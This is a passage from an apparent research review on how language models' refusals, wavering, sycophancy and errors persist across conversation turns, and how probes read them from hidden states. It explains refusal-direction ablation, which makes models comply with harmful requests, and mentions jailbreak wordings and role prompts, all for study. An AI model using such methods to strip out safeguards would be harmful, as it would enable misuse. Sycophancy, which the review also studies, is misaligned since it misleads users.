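Salmani and Lewis also found that the models' replies did not become safer when the user's messages did. After turns 30 to 40, the classifier labeled about half or more of the user's messages safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the share of safe replies stayed lower and fell further. If each reply depended only on whether the latest message was openly harmful, the replies should have improved too. The user's messages could still explain the decline in another way, because a message that looks harmless by itself can pursue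 the original request. Salmani and Lewis therefore do not conclude that accumulated context is the sole cause.

### Unobserved states of reliability

A hidden Markov model adds unobserved states, which could represent the difference between restless and stubborn pairs, or between good and bad stretches of one session. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) fitted one to language models' successes and failures on benchmark tasks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of tasks without clearing the conversation between tasks. Each language model had one session of reading questions, which the researchers call reasoning, and one of programming problems. The data were the order of the tasks, the dataset each came from and whether the answer was right.

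In the fitted model, the chance of a right answer depends on the unobserved state and on the dataset. The researchers used Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each probability instead of a single best estimate. To choose the number of states, they fitted the model to the first 70 percent of each session and computed the logarithm of the probability it gave to the remaining outcomes. Scores closer to zero are better:

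| Number of states | Claude, reasoning | Claude, coding | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −72.43 | −21.54 | −70.20 | −25.63 |
| 2 | −72.23 | −23.12 | −70.37 | −25.40 |
| 3 | −72.22 | −23.05 | −70.38 | −25.36 |
| 4 | −72.21 | −22.95 | −70.37 | −25.34 |

This is a much better test than matching an average, because the model has to assign probabilities to particular outcomes that were not used to fit it. But the results give little support to the extra states. A one-state model, which has no memory, scored best in two of the four sessions. In the other two, the researchers settled on three states, which improved the score by 0.21 and 0.27. Exponentiating these gains shows that the three-state model made the held-out outcomes 1.24 and 1.31 times as probable, which is very weak evidence from one session each. When the researchers generated artificial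 data from a process with persistent states, the gain was about 21, or 3 percent of the score, compared with 0.3 and 1 percent in the real sessions.

A three-state model returns three states even when the data don't support them. The three states for Claude's reasoning session look meaningful, with success rates of 95, 66 and 16 percent and transition probabilities that imply average stays of about 45, 21 and 16 tasks. The researchers also shuffled the tasks together with their outcomes, which destroys any dependence on order, and refitted the model. Estimated reliability barely changed, from 0.893 to 0.889, and the width of its uncertainty interval went from 0.218 to 0.228.

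That result also weakens the study's main argument that models assuming independent outcomes give intervals that are too narrow. The interval stayed wide after shuffling removed the dependence. On artificial data with independent outcomes, the hidden Markov model's interval was 0.146 wide, against 0.026 for the model that assumed independence. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from the hidden Markov model's added flexibility. It would be more informative to check whether the three-state model's small advantage in prediction disappears after shuffling.

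Even a clear advantage could come from runs of hard questions, just as runs of similar requests can make refusals look persistent. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions in the same order, each in a fresh conversation, and seeing whether the failures still came in runs. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues caution that their sessions are not direct evidence of how context accumulates in real use.

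### Attractors and equilibria

Labeling a reply right or wrong ignores most of its content. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for states in the whole text. In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a set of conditions that a system approaches from many starting points and then stays in. Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between copies of one model and some between different models. They used a separate network to turn the text of each reply into a vector of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average vector for the topic. They call the space of these vectors a latent space, but it contains no activations from the debating models.

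When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies began near those of other models and gradually moved to a region of their own. Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and the replies ended in similar regions. The models still separated when neither copy had a side to defend. To measure how distinct the regions were, the researchers divided the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies. The eight models they scored had ratios from 1.50 to 4.08, and they interpret ratios above 1 as separation.

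But this score can never fall below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their centers plus the spread of each set, so two sets with the same center and spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated debates are better evidence that the regions are distinct, but the regions are defined by the last of 20 turns, and a longer conversation might not stay in them.

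In debates between different models, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved along a line from its usual final position to its partner's. On a scale where 1 means reaching the partner's position, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. A judge model found that Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself more than the other models did, and that its partners also did so more than when they debated copies of themselves. The models also moved sideways from this line, by averages of 0.73 to 0.89 of its length. Where a model ends up therefore depends on its partner, so an attractor estimated from one kind of partner describes the pairing as much as the model.

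Another possibility is that there are no separate states at all. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats drift as a continuous quantity *D* and fits its change from one turn to the next:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise.

If *b* is negative, large values of drift tend to shrink, and drift levels off around −*a*/*b*. Labels such as "on task" and "drifted" would then divide a scale at arbitrary points. The correlation between drift and its next change was below −0.7, which the paper presents as evidence of a force restoring equilibrium. But independent draws around a fixed average would give a correlation of about −0.7, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one, so evidence for such a force would have to exceed this baseline.

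### Predicting individual conversations

A stronger test is to hold out whole conversations and compute the probability each candidate model assigns to every next label, given what came before. A first-order chain that represents conversations well should predict these labels about as well as the alternatives. Those should include a higher-order chain, a chain whose probabilities depend on the user's latest message, and one whose probabilities depend on the turn number. In the example of restless and stubborn pairs, the average curve doesn't show a problem, but a higher-order chain would predict the labels better than a first-order chain because it can distinguish a deadlocked pair from one that keeps switching.

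Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) come closest to such a test in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. They applied survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for an event to occur, to 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models. Each conversation began with a correct answer, which the user then challenged up to eight times. The event was the first wrong answer, and they estimated its risk from the question's subject and difficulty, the model, the length of the user's message and how much the message differed in meaning from earlier text.

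The models were fitted to 80 percent of the conversations and tested on the rest. The main measure was the concordance index, the chance that a model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two conversations fails first. Random guessing scores 0.5. Two versions of the Cox model, which updates the risk at each turn, scored 0.861 and 0.868, and the best model scored 0.874.

No chain of labels could do this, because every surviving conversation has the same label history until the first wrong answer. A chain of any order therefore gives all of them the same risk and scores 0.5. The result shows that information outside the labels helps to forecast individual conversations. How much of the improvement comes from the user's messages is unclear from this result, since the question and the identity of the model also contribute.

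The 0.874 score needs particular caution because the statistical models that achieved it summarize the user's messages over a conversation. If that summary stops when the language model fails, longer-lasting conversations automatically accumulate more change in meaning. This would inflate the score and could also help explain the surprising finding that accumulated change seemed to protect language models from failure. If the summary runs to the end of the conversation, it includes messages that a forecaster would not yet have seen.

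Behavior can also depend on the turn number. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either took a small reward and stopped or waited for a larger one. They collected 84,540 runs from eight models and estimated the hazard, which is the chance that an agent still waiting at a given step stops there. Their regression had a separate term for each step, so the hazard could vary between steps, whereas a first-order chain with fixed probabilities would keep it constant. For some models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, the hazard spiked early, which can't be seen from the overall stopping rate.

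The reasons agents gave for stopping also varied with when they stopped. Among those that stopped in the first six steps, 43 percent cited impulse or craving. Among those that stopped in the last six, 16 percent did, and the most common reason was weighing benefits against drawbacks. Showing agents what others had chosen had almost no effect on how often they stopped, but some then cited their peers as a reason. The label "stopped" thus covers several kinds of explanation. Bogdanov and colleagues treat these explanations as further behavior to classify, not as evidence of what caused the choice.

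### What a fitted state refers to

An unobserved state in a statistical model is defined by the outputs it predicts. The data cannot determine how many such states there are, because an analyst can split one state into two identical copies without changing the probability of any sequence of outputs. The states may also describe something other than the language model. Fitting a hidden Markov model to the invented debates would produce restless and stubborn states, but the scenarios alone might explain the difference, since some leave more room for doubt than others.

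Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues likewise describe their states as constructs inferred from benchmark outcomes "rather than internal LLM states". They say they chose three states as a compromise between predictive performance and complexity, and do not present three as the true number.

A statistical model fitted only to transcripts can be defended as a useful summary of outputs, even if it corresponds to nothing inside the network. In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pendyala tried to forecast failures in 553 public conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A text classifier rated each reply on seven qualities, including relevance, completeness and internal consistency. Pendyala combined the ratings from recent turns into an instability score and used clustering to divide the scores into three risk levels. Gemini-2.5-Flash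 labeled the actual failures, and people checked samples of its labels.

In 81 percent of comparisons on test conversations, the score was higher for a turn followed by a failure within three turns than for another turn. The chance of a failure within three turns was 38 percent from the low-risk state, 68 percent from the middle state and 89 percent from the high-risk state. The differences were smaller on separate sets of conversations. In one set, the chance of failure within five turns rose from 46 percent in the low-risk state to 71 percent in the high-risk state. In another, the chance of failure within one turn did not clearly differ between states, and failure within ten turns was only 1.19 times as likely from the high-risk state as from the low-risk state.

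Pendyala also argues that the states represent lasting phases, because they persist longer than chance would predict. Part of that persistence comes from how the score is calculated. It uses windows of recent turns, and neighboring turns share most of their windows, so even ratings that varied independently would produce runs of similar scores. The forecasts do not depend on this argument. Instability also rose before failures compared with earlier turns of the same conversation, so the score does more than separate easy conversations from hard ones. Pendyala regards a risk state as a statistical signature of the conversation and "not as a literal internal variable".

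A company that uses a closed model could compute such a score during a conversation, before it knows whether any reply has failed. Li and colleagues built a similar monitor from one of their survival models, and it flagged most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alarms. To be useful, the forecasts must stay accurate on new conversations, which needs checking because the differences were smaller on Pendyala's separate sets. A developer's update to the model could also make the fitted probabilities wrong, and no one could detect this from the statistics alone. A warning based only on text cannot identify which activations, if any, someone would have to change to prevent the failure.

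## Reading refusal, compliance and wavering from hidden states

When a model's weights are public, researchers can look for such activations directly. The simplest approach examines a single moment, usually the last token before the reply begins. If the label "refuse" has an internal counterpart, hidden states at that moment should differ between requests the model is about to refuse and those it is about to answer. Most of this research uses single requests rather than long conversations, and far more of it concerns refusal than wavering.

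### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a method called difference of means, which many later studies adopted. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer, record the hidden states of the tokens that the chat software adds after the instruction to mark where the reply should start.
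2. For one layer and one token position, subtract the average of the harmless vectors from the average of the harmful ones. The result is a candidate direction.
3. Repeat step 2 for every layer and position, and try each candidate on 32 further instructions of each kind. Keep the one that best prevents refusals when ablated and best causes them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behavior little.

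Suppose each hidden state contained only two numbers. Two harmful instructions give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with an average of (5, 6). Two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with an average of (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction scaled to length one is *r* = (0.6, 0.8). A vector's score is its dot product with *r*. The harmful average scores 7.8 and the harmless one 2.8, so the midpoint is 5.3. A new vector (4, 4) scores 5.6, just on the harmful side. Ablation subtracts 5.6 times *r* from it and leaves (0.64, −0.48), which scores 0. This is well below the harmless average, so ablation does not turn a harmful request's vector into a typical harmless one.

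Arditi and colleagues applied the method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and token made them comply far more often, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. They concluded that this single direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

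However, the size of the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. After the researchers removed the direction from the weights of Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 79.9 percent of a set of harmful test requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6 percent when it had its default one.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents harm, refusal or a blend of the two. The method sorts instructions by whether they are harmful, not by whether the model refused them. Because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few harmless ones, sorting by refusal would give almost the same groups.

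### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that models refused. The researchers read hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the tokens that the chat software adds after the instruction. At each position, they checked whether the hidden states for these requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for answered harmless ones.

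Hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model went on to answer or refuse. A harmful request that the model answered therefore resembled other harmful requests at the first position and ordinary answered requests at the second. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the directions for harmfulness and refusal (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

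Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the directions' effects. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

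A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an online summary of the work, objected that "No" is an answer to this question, not a refusal to answer it. The researchers replied that they had named the direction for its function, eliciting words that express refusal, and that this may be shallower than a decision to decline. If so, it is unsurprising that the direction closely matches labels from phrase matching, since both concern the same words.

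The harmfulness reading needs caution too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction for each of 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the readings at the end of the instruction depended on which token came last, such as a period or a question mark. Correcting for this left some signal, and later work such as *HARC* (2026) still treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

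Given this distinction, an analyst's labels "refuse" and "comply" could at best match the refusal reading. In the padlock conversation, the harmfulness reading might stay high throughout while the labels changed from "refuse" to "comply".

### One label, several directions

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, and these had typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. They also ablated each direction and tested the model on a shared pool of prompts it had refused. Ablating a direction from a single category eliminated at most 14 percent of these refusals, while ablating one computed from a mixture of all 11 categories eliminated 81 percent. Ablating the direction for safety refusals eliminated only 2 percent, which is hard to reconcile with another of the study's tests, in which safety refusals nearly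 disappeared.

Joad and colleagues broke the hidden states down into simpler features to explain why adding different directions has similar effects. They found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and many more features tied to particular styles, such as terse expressions of confusion or legal disclaimers. Steering along any of the directions appears to strengthen the shared core, while the rest of the direction affects the refusal's style.

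The prompts may account for some of the distance between the directions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals over safety with refusals over missing knowledge, using prompts that shared a topic and most of their wording. Depending on the model, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. In Gemma-2-9B, which both teams studied, it was 0.71. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them. This adds no further evidence of similarity, because it follows from the cosine alone, and even two directions at right angles would each have a component of 0.71.

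Their probes show the remaining difference between the two kinds of refusal more clearly. A probe trained to tell safety refusals from answerable requests classified knowledge refusals correctly 81 to 86 percent of the time. A probe trained on knowledge refusals classified safety refusals correctly only 58 to 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Much of the signal for missing knowledge therefore does not carry over to safety refusals.

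*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also revises the claim that a single direction controls refusal. It found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, and every direction inside a cone controlled refusal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that a probe using the whole vector read the decision to refuse with an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random refusal above a random non-refusal) of about 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single direction. Steering along that direction had little effect.

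A single direction is thus a convenient way to control refusal in many models, but it leaves out information about whether and why the model will refuse.

### Predicting the reply before it begins

Readability is the claim that a probe can recover the label from hidden states. The most direct way to test it is to predict the outcome before the model has written anything. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-2-13B in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They combined 50 harmful requests, each in a fixed wording designed to get past refusals, with a default system prompt and five others that gave the model different personalities. For each of the 300 resulting examples, they recorded the hidden state of the last input token and had GPT-4 judge whether the reply complied.

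A probe on these vectors had an AUROC of 0.971 at layer 4, 0.976 at layer 16 and 0.974 at layer 32. The probe's average score for each system prompt had a correlation of 0.94 with how often the model complied under that prompt. The researchers do not claim that the direction causes compliance, and they ran no intervention to test whether it does.

The accuracy is high, but the 300 examples contain only 50 distinct requests, which makes them easier to predict than 300 unrelated ones. The researchers tested the probe by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains it on four fifths of the examples and tests it on the rest. They balanced the outcomes across the five parts but do not describe keeping all six versions of a request together. If versions of the same request appeared in both training and test sets, the probe could have learned which requests usually succeed. The strong result at layer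 4, before most of the network's computation, also suggests that features close to the text carry much of the information. The AUROC fell to 0.890 on examples with role prompts that users had shared online. That is still high, but these examples used the same requests.

In a 2026 Dartmouth thesis, by contrast, Xu read hidden states after the model had begun replying. The Llama-3.2-1B data contained 752 refusals of harmful requests and only 47 cases of compliance. Xu dropped 48 replies that fit no clear category, some of which may have been wavering.

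The detector ranked replies well, but its yes-or-no decisions were poor. Its accuracy of 88.3 percent and F1 score of 0.481 imply that it caught 13 of the 14 complying replies in the test set but also flagged 27 refusals. Labeling every reply a refusal would have been 94 percent accurate. Xu also steered the 14 cases toward refusal. At the best strength, 11 of them stopped complying, while all 50 harmless requests still got ordinary answers. The pilot did not test steering in a random direction for comparison.

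### Controls for a probe

A probe's accuracy means little without knowing how well a classifier could do from the text alone. In the study by Park and colleagues, compliance rates ranged from 6 to 38 percent depending on the system prompt. Ranking the 300 examples by these rates alone, without using the activations or the requests, would give an AUROC of 0.67. A proper baseline would also use the requests and would probably do better. When the hidden states come from the reply, as in Xu's thesis, the baseline should use the same opening words of the reply.

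*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used a smaller model as such a baseline. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 requests with a mildly awkward premise, such as a message with an unkind purpose. It asked for clarification on 42 of them and gave a substantive answer to the rest. A probe on the last token before the reply predicted which it would do with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had written none of the replies. Nearly 60 percent of the probe's advantage over chance could therefore come from any model that represents how ambiguous a request is. The remaining 14 or so points might reflect the larger model's decision, or just a more detailed representation of the same request.

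The test data must also be separate from the training data. The context at turn five contains turns one to four word for word, so hidden states from neighboring turns can be very similar. If a researcher randomly splits turns between the training and test sets, a probe can succeed by picking up features of a particular conversation. Holding out whole conversations prevents this. Repeated requests should also stay together on one side of the split. Even if a probe passes this test, one trained on short prompts may not measure the same thing late in a long conversation.

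When harmful and harmless instructions come from different datasets, a probe can also tell them apart by topic, length or style. Matching the wording of the two classes removes this shortcut. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts from shared templates, such as a question about how to find someone's phone number. One version named a fictional person, one named a real and sensitive target, and two were close variants that the model could properly answer. Probes separated safety refusals from their answerable counterparts with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.86. The researchers also trained probes on shuffled labels to measure how well the method scores when the labels carry no information.

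Matching cannot fully isolate the decision to refuse, though. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six of their models refused the requests they were meant to refuse and answered the others, so every refusal still coincided with a difference in the request. The strictest match would compare different outcomes from identical prompts, but then the hidden states before the reply would also be identical. A probe reading those states can at best estimate the probability of refusal. If a model refuses a request in six samples out of ten, the best possible prediction is that it always refuses, which is wrong for the other four. Park and colleagues avoided this limit by having the model always choose its most likely token.

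Even with these precautions, researchers need an intervention to show that the model uses the information the probe detects. They also need to compare it with an equally strong intervention in a random direction. Jalal-Kamali computed a direction from half of the 100 requests, ablated it while the model answered the other half, and then swapped the halves. In total, the model asked for clarification 14 times, down from 44 without ablation. Ablating a random direction only reduced the count to 42, even though it changed the wording of most replies.

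### What wavering could be

Asking for clarification is one of several behaviors that an analyst might call wavering. Others include hedging, giving general information in place of specific help, and refusing before going on to answer. Such replies could arise in several ways, each of which predicts a different pattern:

| If wavering is | Hidden states should show |
| --- | --- |
| a distinct internal state | a separate group of vectors, away from the line between refusal and compliance |
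| a midpoint on a continuum | vectors concentrated between refusal and compliance, and more wavering after a moderate push from either side |
| a mixture across samples | one vector before the reply that leads to refusal in some samples and compliance in others, with the vectors separating once the reply begins |
| a mixture across tokens | vectors that move between the refusal and compliance groups within a single reply |
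| a product of the judge's scale | no grouping that survives a change in the labeling rule |

Some common measurements cannot distinguish a reply whose tokens are split between the refusal and compliance groups from one whose tokens all lie in between. Averaging over the first eight tokens, as Xu did, would hide the difference, because four tokens in each group would average to the same middle position as eight intermediate tokens.

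The best evidence for a distinct state comes from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Researchers found a direction in its hidden states for asking for clarification, which they could read, strengthen and remove. The directions computed from the two halves of the data were similar (a cosine of 0.82). But the researchers compared asking with answering, and their data included almost no refusals, so the result cannot show whether asking lies off the line between refusal and compliance. Nor does it establish that a hedged reply to a dangerous request involves the same direction.

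When Jalal-Kamali steered along this direction at seven strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, the share of replies asking for clarification was 0, 4, 16, 40, 50, 60 and 86 percent. Each reply received a single label, so this apparent continuum could come from requests that each switch abruptly from one behavior to the other, at different strengths.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, offer better evidence for a midpoint. They asked Llama-3.1-8B open-ended questions about hazardous knowledge ten times each and measured how closely the hidden states before the reply aligned with a refusal direction. Alignment was lowest for questions the model never refused, higher for those it refused one to five times, and highest for those it refused six or more times. The last group had an average cosine of 0.11 to 0.12, compared with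 about 0.03 for harmless requests and 0.34 for clearly harmful ones. The pattern was much weaker in a second model, Qwen3-8B.

These are group averages, so they don't show where individual questions lie. An average of 0.07 could come from questions all near 0.07, or from equal numbers at 0.03 and 0.11. Xu's steering pilot is slight evidence against wavering being halfway between compliance and refusal. A weak push toward refusal turned 10 of the 14 complying replies into refusals and left four unchanged, and none was classed as unclear. At three times that strength, two were unclear. If wavering were a midpoint, a moderate push should have produced more of it, but 14 cases are too few to be sure.

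Mixtures across samples do occur. Larsen's repeated sampling, described earlier, gave many prompts more than one label. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found the same in models that write out their reasoning before they reply. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five reasoning traces and then five replies from each trace, and scored every reply for compliance from 0 to 1. For some prompts, the standard deviation was near 0.5 across all replies but near 0 among replies from the same trace. A standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale requires half the scores to be 0 and half to be 1, so the replies to these prompts were almost all either clear refusals or full compliance, in about equal numbers.

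In one of the models, compliance often depended on the first sentence of the reasoning. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. An analyst who averaged over samples might describe such a model as wavering, although no single reply wavered. This does not explain replies that are themselves mixed. Explaining those would require following the hidden states from token to token.

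The labeling rule also affects what counts as wavering. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines partial compliance as general information that the user cannot act on, given without an explicit refusal, and treats it as a kind of refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it states one, even if the requested content follows. Park and colleagues had their judge rate replies from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as compliance, which put a reply rated 9 in the same class as an outright refusal. Probes trained under these rules would have different decision boundaries even for the same model and replies.

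Jalal-Kamali's judges, like Larsen's, agreed less on intermediate categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.90 on whether a model had resisted an instruction or complied with it, but 0.41 on three kinds of compliance, one of them partial. *Jagged Judges* (2026) had nine models grade the same items with two options and on a five-point scale, then challenged their verdicts. The verdicts tended to shift in opposite directions on the two scales, so whether a reply is graded as intermediate can depend on the scale as well as on the reply.

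The wording of the prompt can produce hedging too. In *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a model hedged on all 22 prompts that described sensitive biological topics by category. Given 100 explicit questions instead, it refused 67, answered 33 and hedged on none. Partial compliance may also be too rare to study easily. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), it made up only 4 percent of replies to harmful requests, compared with 17 percent for full compliance.

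None of these studies establishes how a model represents wavering internally. A decisive study would sample many replies to each request, label them under several rules, and record the hidden states at every token. It could then test whether the hidden states of replies that every rule labels as wavering lie between those of refusal and compliance, form their own cluster, or alternate between the two from passage to passage. Over several turns, a model might also move only part of the way from one state to another.

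## Studies that examine both label sequences and hidden states

Tracking how a model moves from one state to another requires a label and a hidden state for every reply in a conversation, and few researchers have collected both. The most extensive attempt is *Old Habits Die Hard*, which is also the source of the SORRY-Bench transition matrix. Simhi and colleagues relate the persistence of labels to the positions of hidden states, and conclude that a model can become "geometrically trapped" in the behavior it has just shown.

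### Conversations built from similar questions

The study covers three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) and three behaviors, with two datasets for each behavior. SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer contain requests that a safe model should refuse. Natural Questions and TriviaQA contain factual questions, and any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. In the two sycophancy datasets, a user proposes an answer to a factual question and asks whether the model agrees. When the user is right but claims to be usually wrong, a sycophantic model fails to confirm the answer. When the user is wrong but claims expertise, a sycophantic model agrees.

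The researchers ordered the questions in each dataset by starting with a random question and repeatedly adding the unused question closest in meaning to the last one. Each conversation consisted of 20 consecutive questions from this sequence. They ran 100 conversations for each combination of model and dataset, always took the model's most likely next token, and labeled the replies by matching phrases. Every conversation opened with an example exchange, and on the refusal datasets the example reply was "I refuse to answer that question."

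For the internal representation, they used the hidden state at the first token of each reply. For each model and dataset, they averaged these vectors separately for replies that showed the behavior and replies that did not, then measured the angle between the two averages.

They also measured how far the hidden state turned between consecutive replies. They projected the vectors onto the plane containing the two averages and, for each kind of transition, found the single rotation that best carried the earlier vectors onto the later ones. Dividing this rotation by the angle between the averages gives 0 if the hidden state did not turn and 1 if it turned all the way from one average to the other. Averaged over the three models, and over changes in both directions, the results were:

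| Behavior | Dataset | Trace | Angle (degrees) | Rotation when the label changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 51.9 | 0.94 |
| Refusal | Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 42.3 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | doubtful user | 1.33 | 21.6 | 0.73 |
| Sycophancy | confident user | 1.14 | 24.8 | 0.99 |
| Hallucination | Natural Questions | 1.13 | 10.9 | 0.67 |
| Hallucination | TriviaQA | 1.12 | 11.1 | 0.50 |

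The traces average 1.31, where 1 would mean that the previous label made no difference. On average, the hidden states turned by 0.03 of the angle when the label stayed the same and by 0.77 when it changed. Simhi and colleagues interpret the shortfall from the full angle as a remnant of the previous behavior, and so as further evidence of carryover.

The individual datasets give this interpretation little support. If incomplete rotation were a sign of carryover, the datasets with the largest traces should have the least complete rotations. Instead, rotation is nearly complete on SORRY-Bench, where labels are very persistent, and least complete on TriviaQA, where they hardly persist. Across the six datasets, the rank correlation between trace and rotation is 0.6, the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts, although six points are too few to establish a trend. The researchers attribute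 the nearly complete rotations for the confident user to the rarity of sycophancy there, but they acknowledge that this does not explain the SORRY-Bench result.

### What the angle measures

The small angles for hallucination do not show that the models barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because an angle between two averages depends on where the origin is and ignores how widely the individual vectors spread. Suppose the vectors for right answers average (10, 1), those for wrong answers average (10, −1), and no vector is more than 0.5 from its average. The angle is only 11 degrees, about the same as the measured angle for hallucination, yet a probe could separate the two groups perfectly. Subtracting (9, 0) from every vector would widen the angle to 90 degrees without making the groups any more distinct.

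Another problem is that a hidden state read at the first token of the answer partly reflects the reply's wording. Refusals tend to open with a few stock phrases, and replies to the sycophancy questions often open with some form of yes or no, but right and wrong answers to trivia questions have no characteristic opening. Differences in wording alone could therefore produce the observed order, with the largest angle for refusal and the smallest for hallucination. Stock phrases also make phrase matching more accurate, which reduces labeling errors and raises the trace.

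Researchers could check this by reading the hidden state one position earlier, before the reply has any words, or by comparing refusals with other replies that begin with the same token. Simhi and colleagues varied the layer but not the position. The rank correlation between trace and angle stayed above 0.60 at all four depths they tested and was highest at 85 percent depth, which they used for their main results.

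### Eighteen points in three clusters

The study's central result is a rank correlation of 0.78 between the trace and the angle across 18 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was also 0.78 for 10-turn conversations, and it was 0.82 for 15-turn conversations. The researchers conclude that both measures could capture a similar mechanism.

The reported p-value, below 0.0002, depends on the 18 points being independent. But the points cluster by behavior, as Simhi and colleagues observe, and the three models answered questions from the same six datasets. The correlation comes from the differences between behaviors. Refusal has the largest traces and angles, hallucination has the smallest, and sycophancy is in between. If only the order of the three behaviors is informative, two unrelated measures would agree on it by chance one time in six.

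Within each behavior, however, the larger average trace in the table goes with the smaller average angle. Do-Not-Answer has a slightly larger trace than SORRY-Bench but a smaller angle. The doubtful user produces a larger trace than the confident one but a smaller angle, and the same is true of Natural Questions compared with TriviaQA. Two of these three differences in trace are tiny, so they are weak evidence of a negative relationship, but the averages don't support a positive one within a behavior.

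A correlation across datasets also does not establish that labels and hidden states change together within a conversation. In the study's one test of this, the researchers used the size of the rotation between the hidden states of two consecutive replies to tell whether the label had changed. The AUROC was 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the model, so hidden states tend to rotate more when the label changes. But the test uses the hidden states of both replies, including the one whose label is in question, so it supports only the claim that labels can be read from hidden states. To test whether hidden states improve prediction beyond the labels, the researchers would have to check whether the hidden states of replies with the same label predict the next label.

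### How similar questions imitate memory

The traces may have a simpler explanation in how the researchers built the conversations. Conversations that each stay on one topic can behave like the pooled conversations described earlier, in which a model without memory refused 90 percent of requests in half of the conversations and 10 percent in the other half. In that example, a refusal follows a refusal with probability (0.9² + 0.1²) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82. By symmetry, compliance follows compliance equally often, so the trace is 0.82 + 0.82 = 1.64, which is higher than any average in the study.

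More generally, if refusal rates vary between topics with variance *V* around a mean of *m*, a model without memory produces a trace of

1 + *V* / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

Differences in refusal rates between topics could produce the SORRY-Bench matrix without being extreme. If consecutive requests shared a topic, and the model refused 95 percent of requests on three quarters of the topics and 21 percent on the rest, a refusal would follow a refusal 90 percent of the time and a non-refusal would follow a non-refusal 67 percent of the time, which are the observed figures. The same process could also explain why refusal has the largest traces, because two requests with similar meanings are often equally dangerous, while two similar trivia questions may differ greatly in difficulty.

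The positive higher-order effects that Simhi and colleagues found can also arise without memory. In the memoryless example just fitted to SORRY-Bench, labels one, two and three turns back have effects of 0.57, 0.39 and 0.15, because each further refusal makes it more certain that the topic is dangerous.

The researchers also measured how much a longer history raises the average probability assigned to the labels that occurred, and found a positive gain here too. But they seem to have used the same conversations to estimate the probabilities and to score them. If so, the gain can never be negative, because a longer history only splits the same cases into smaller groups.

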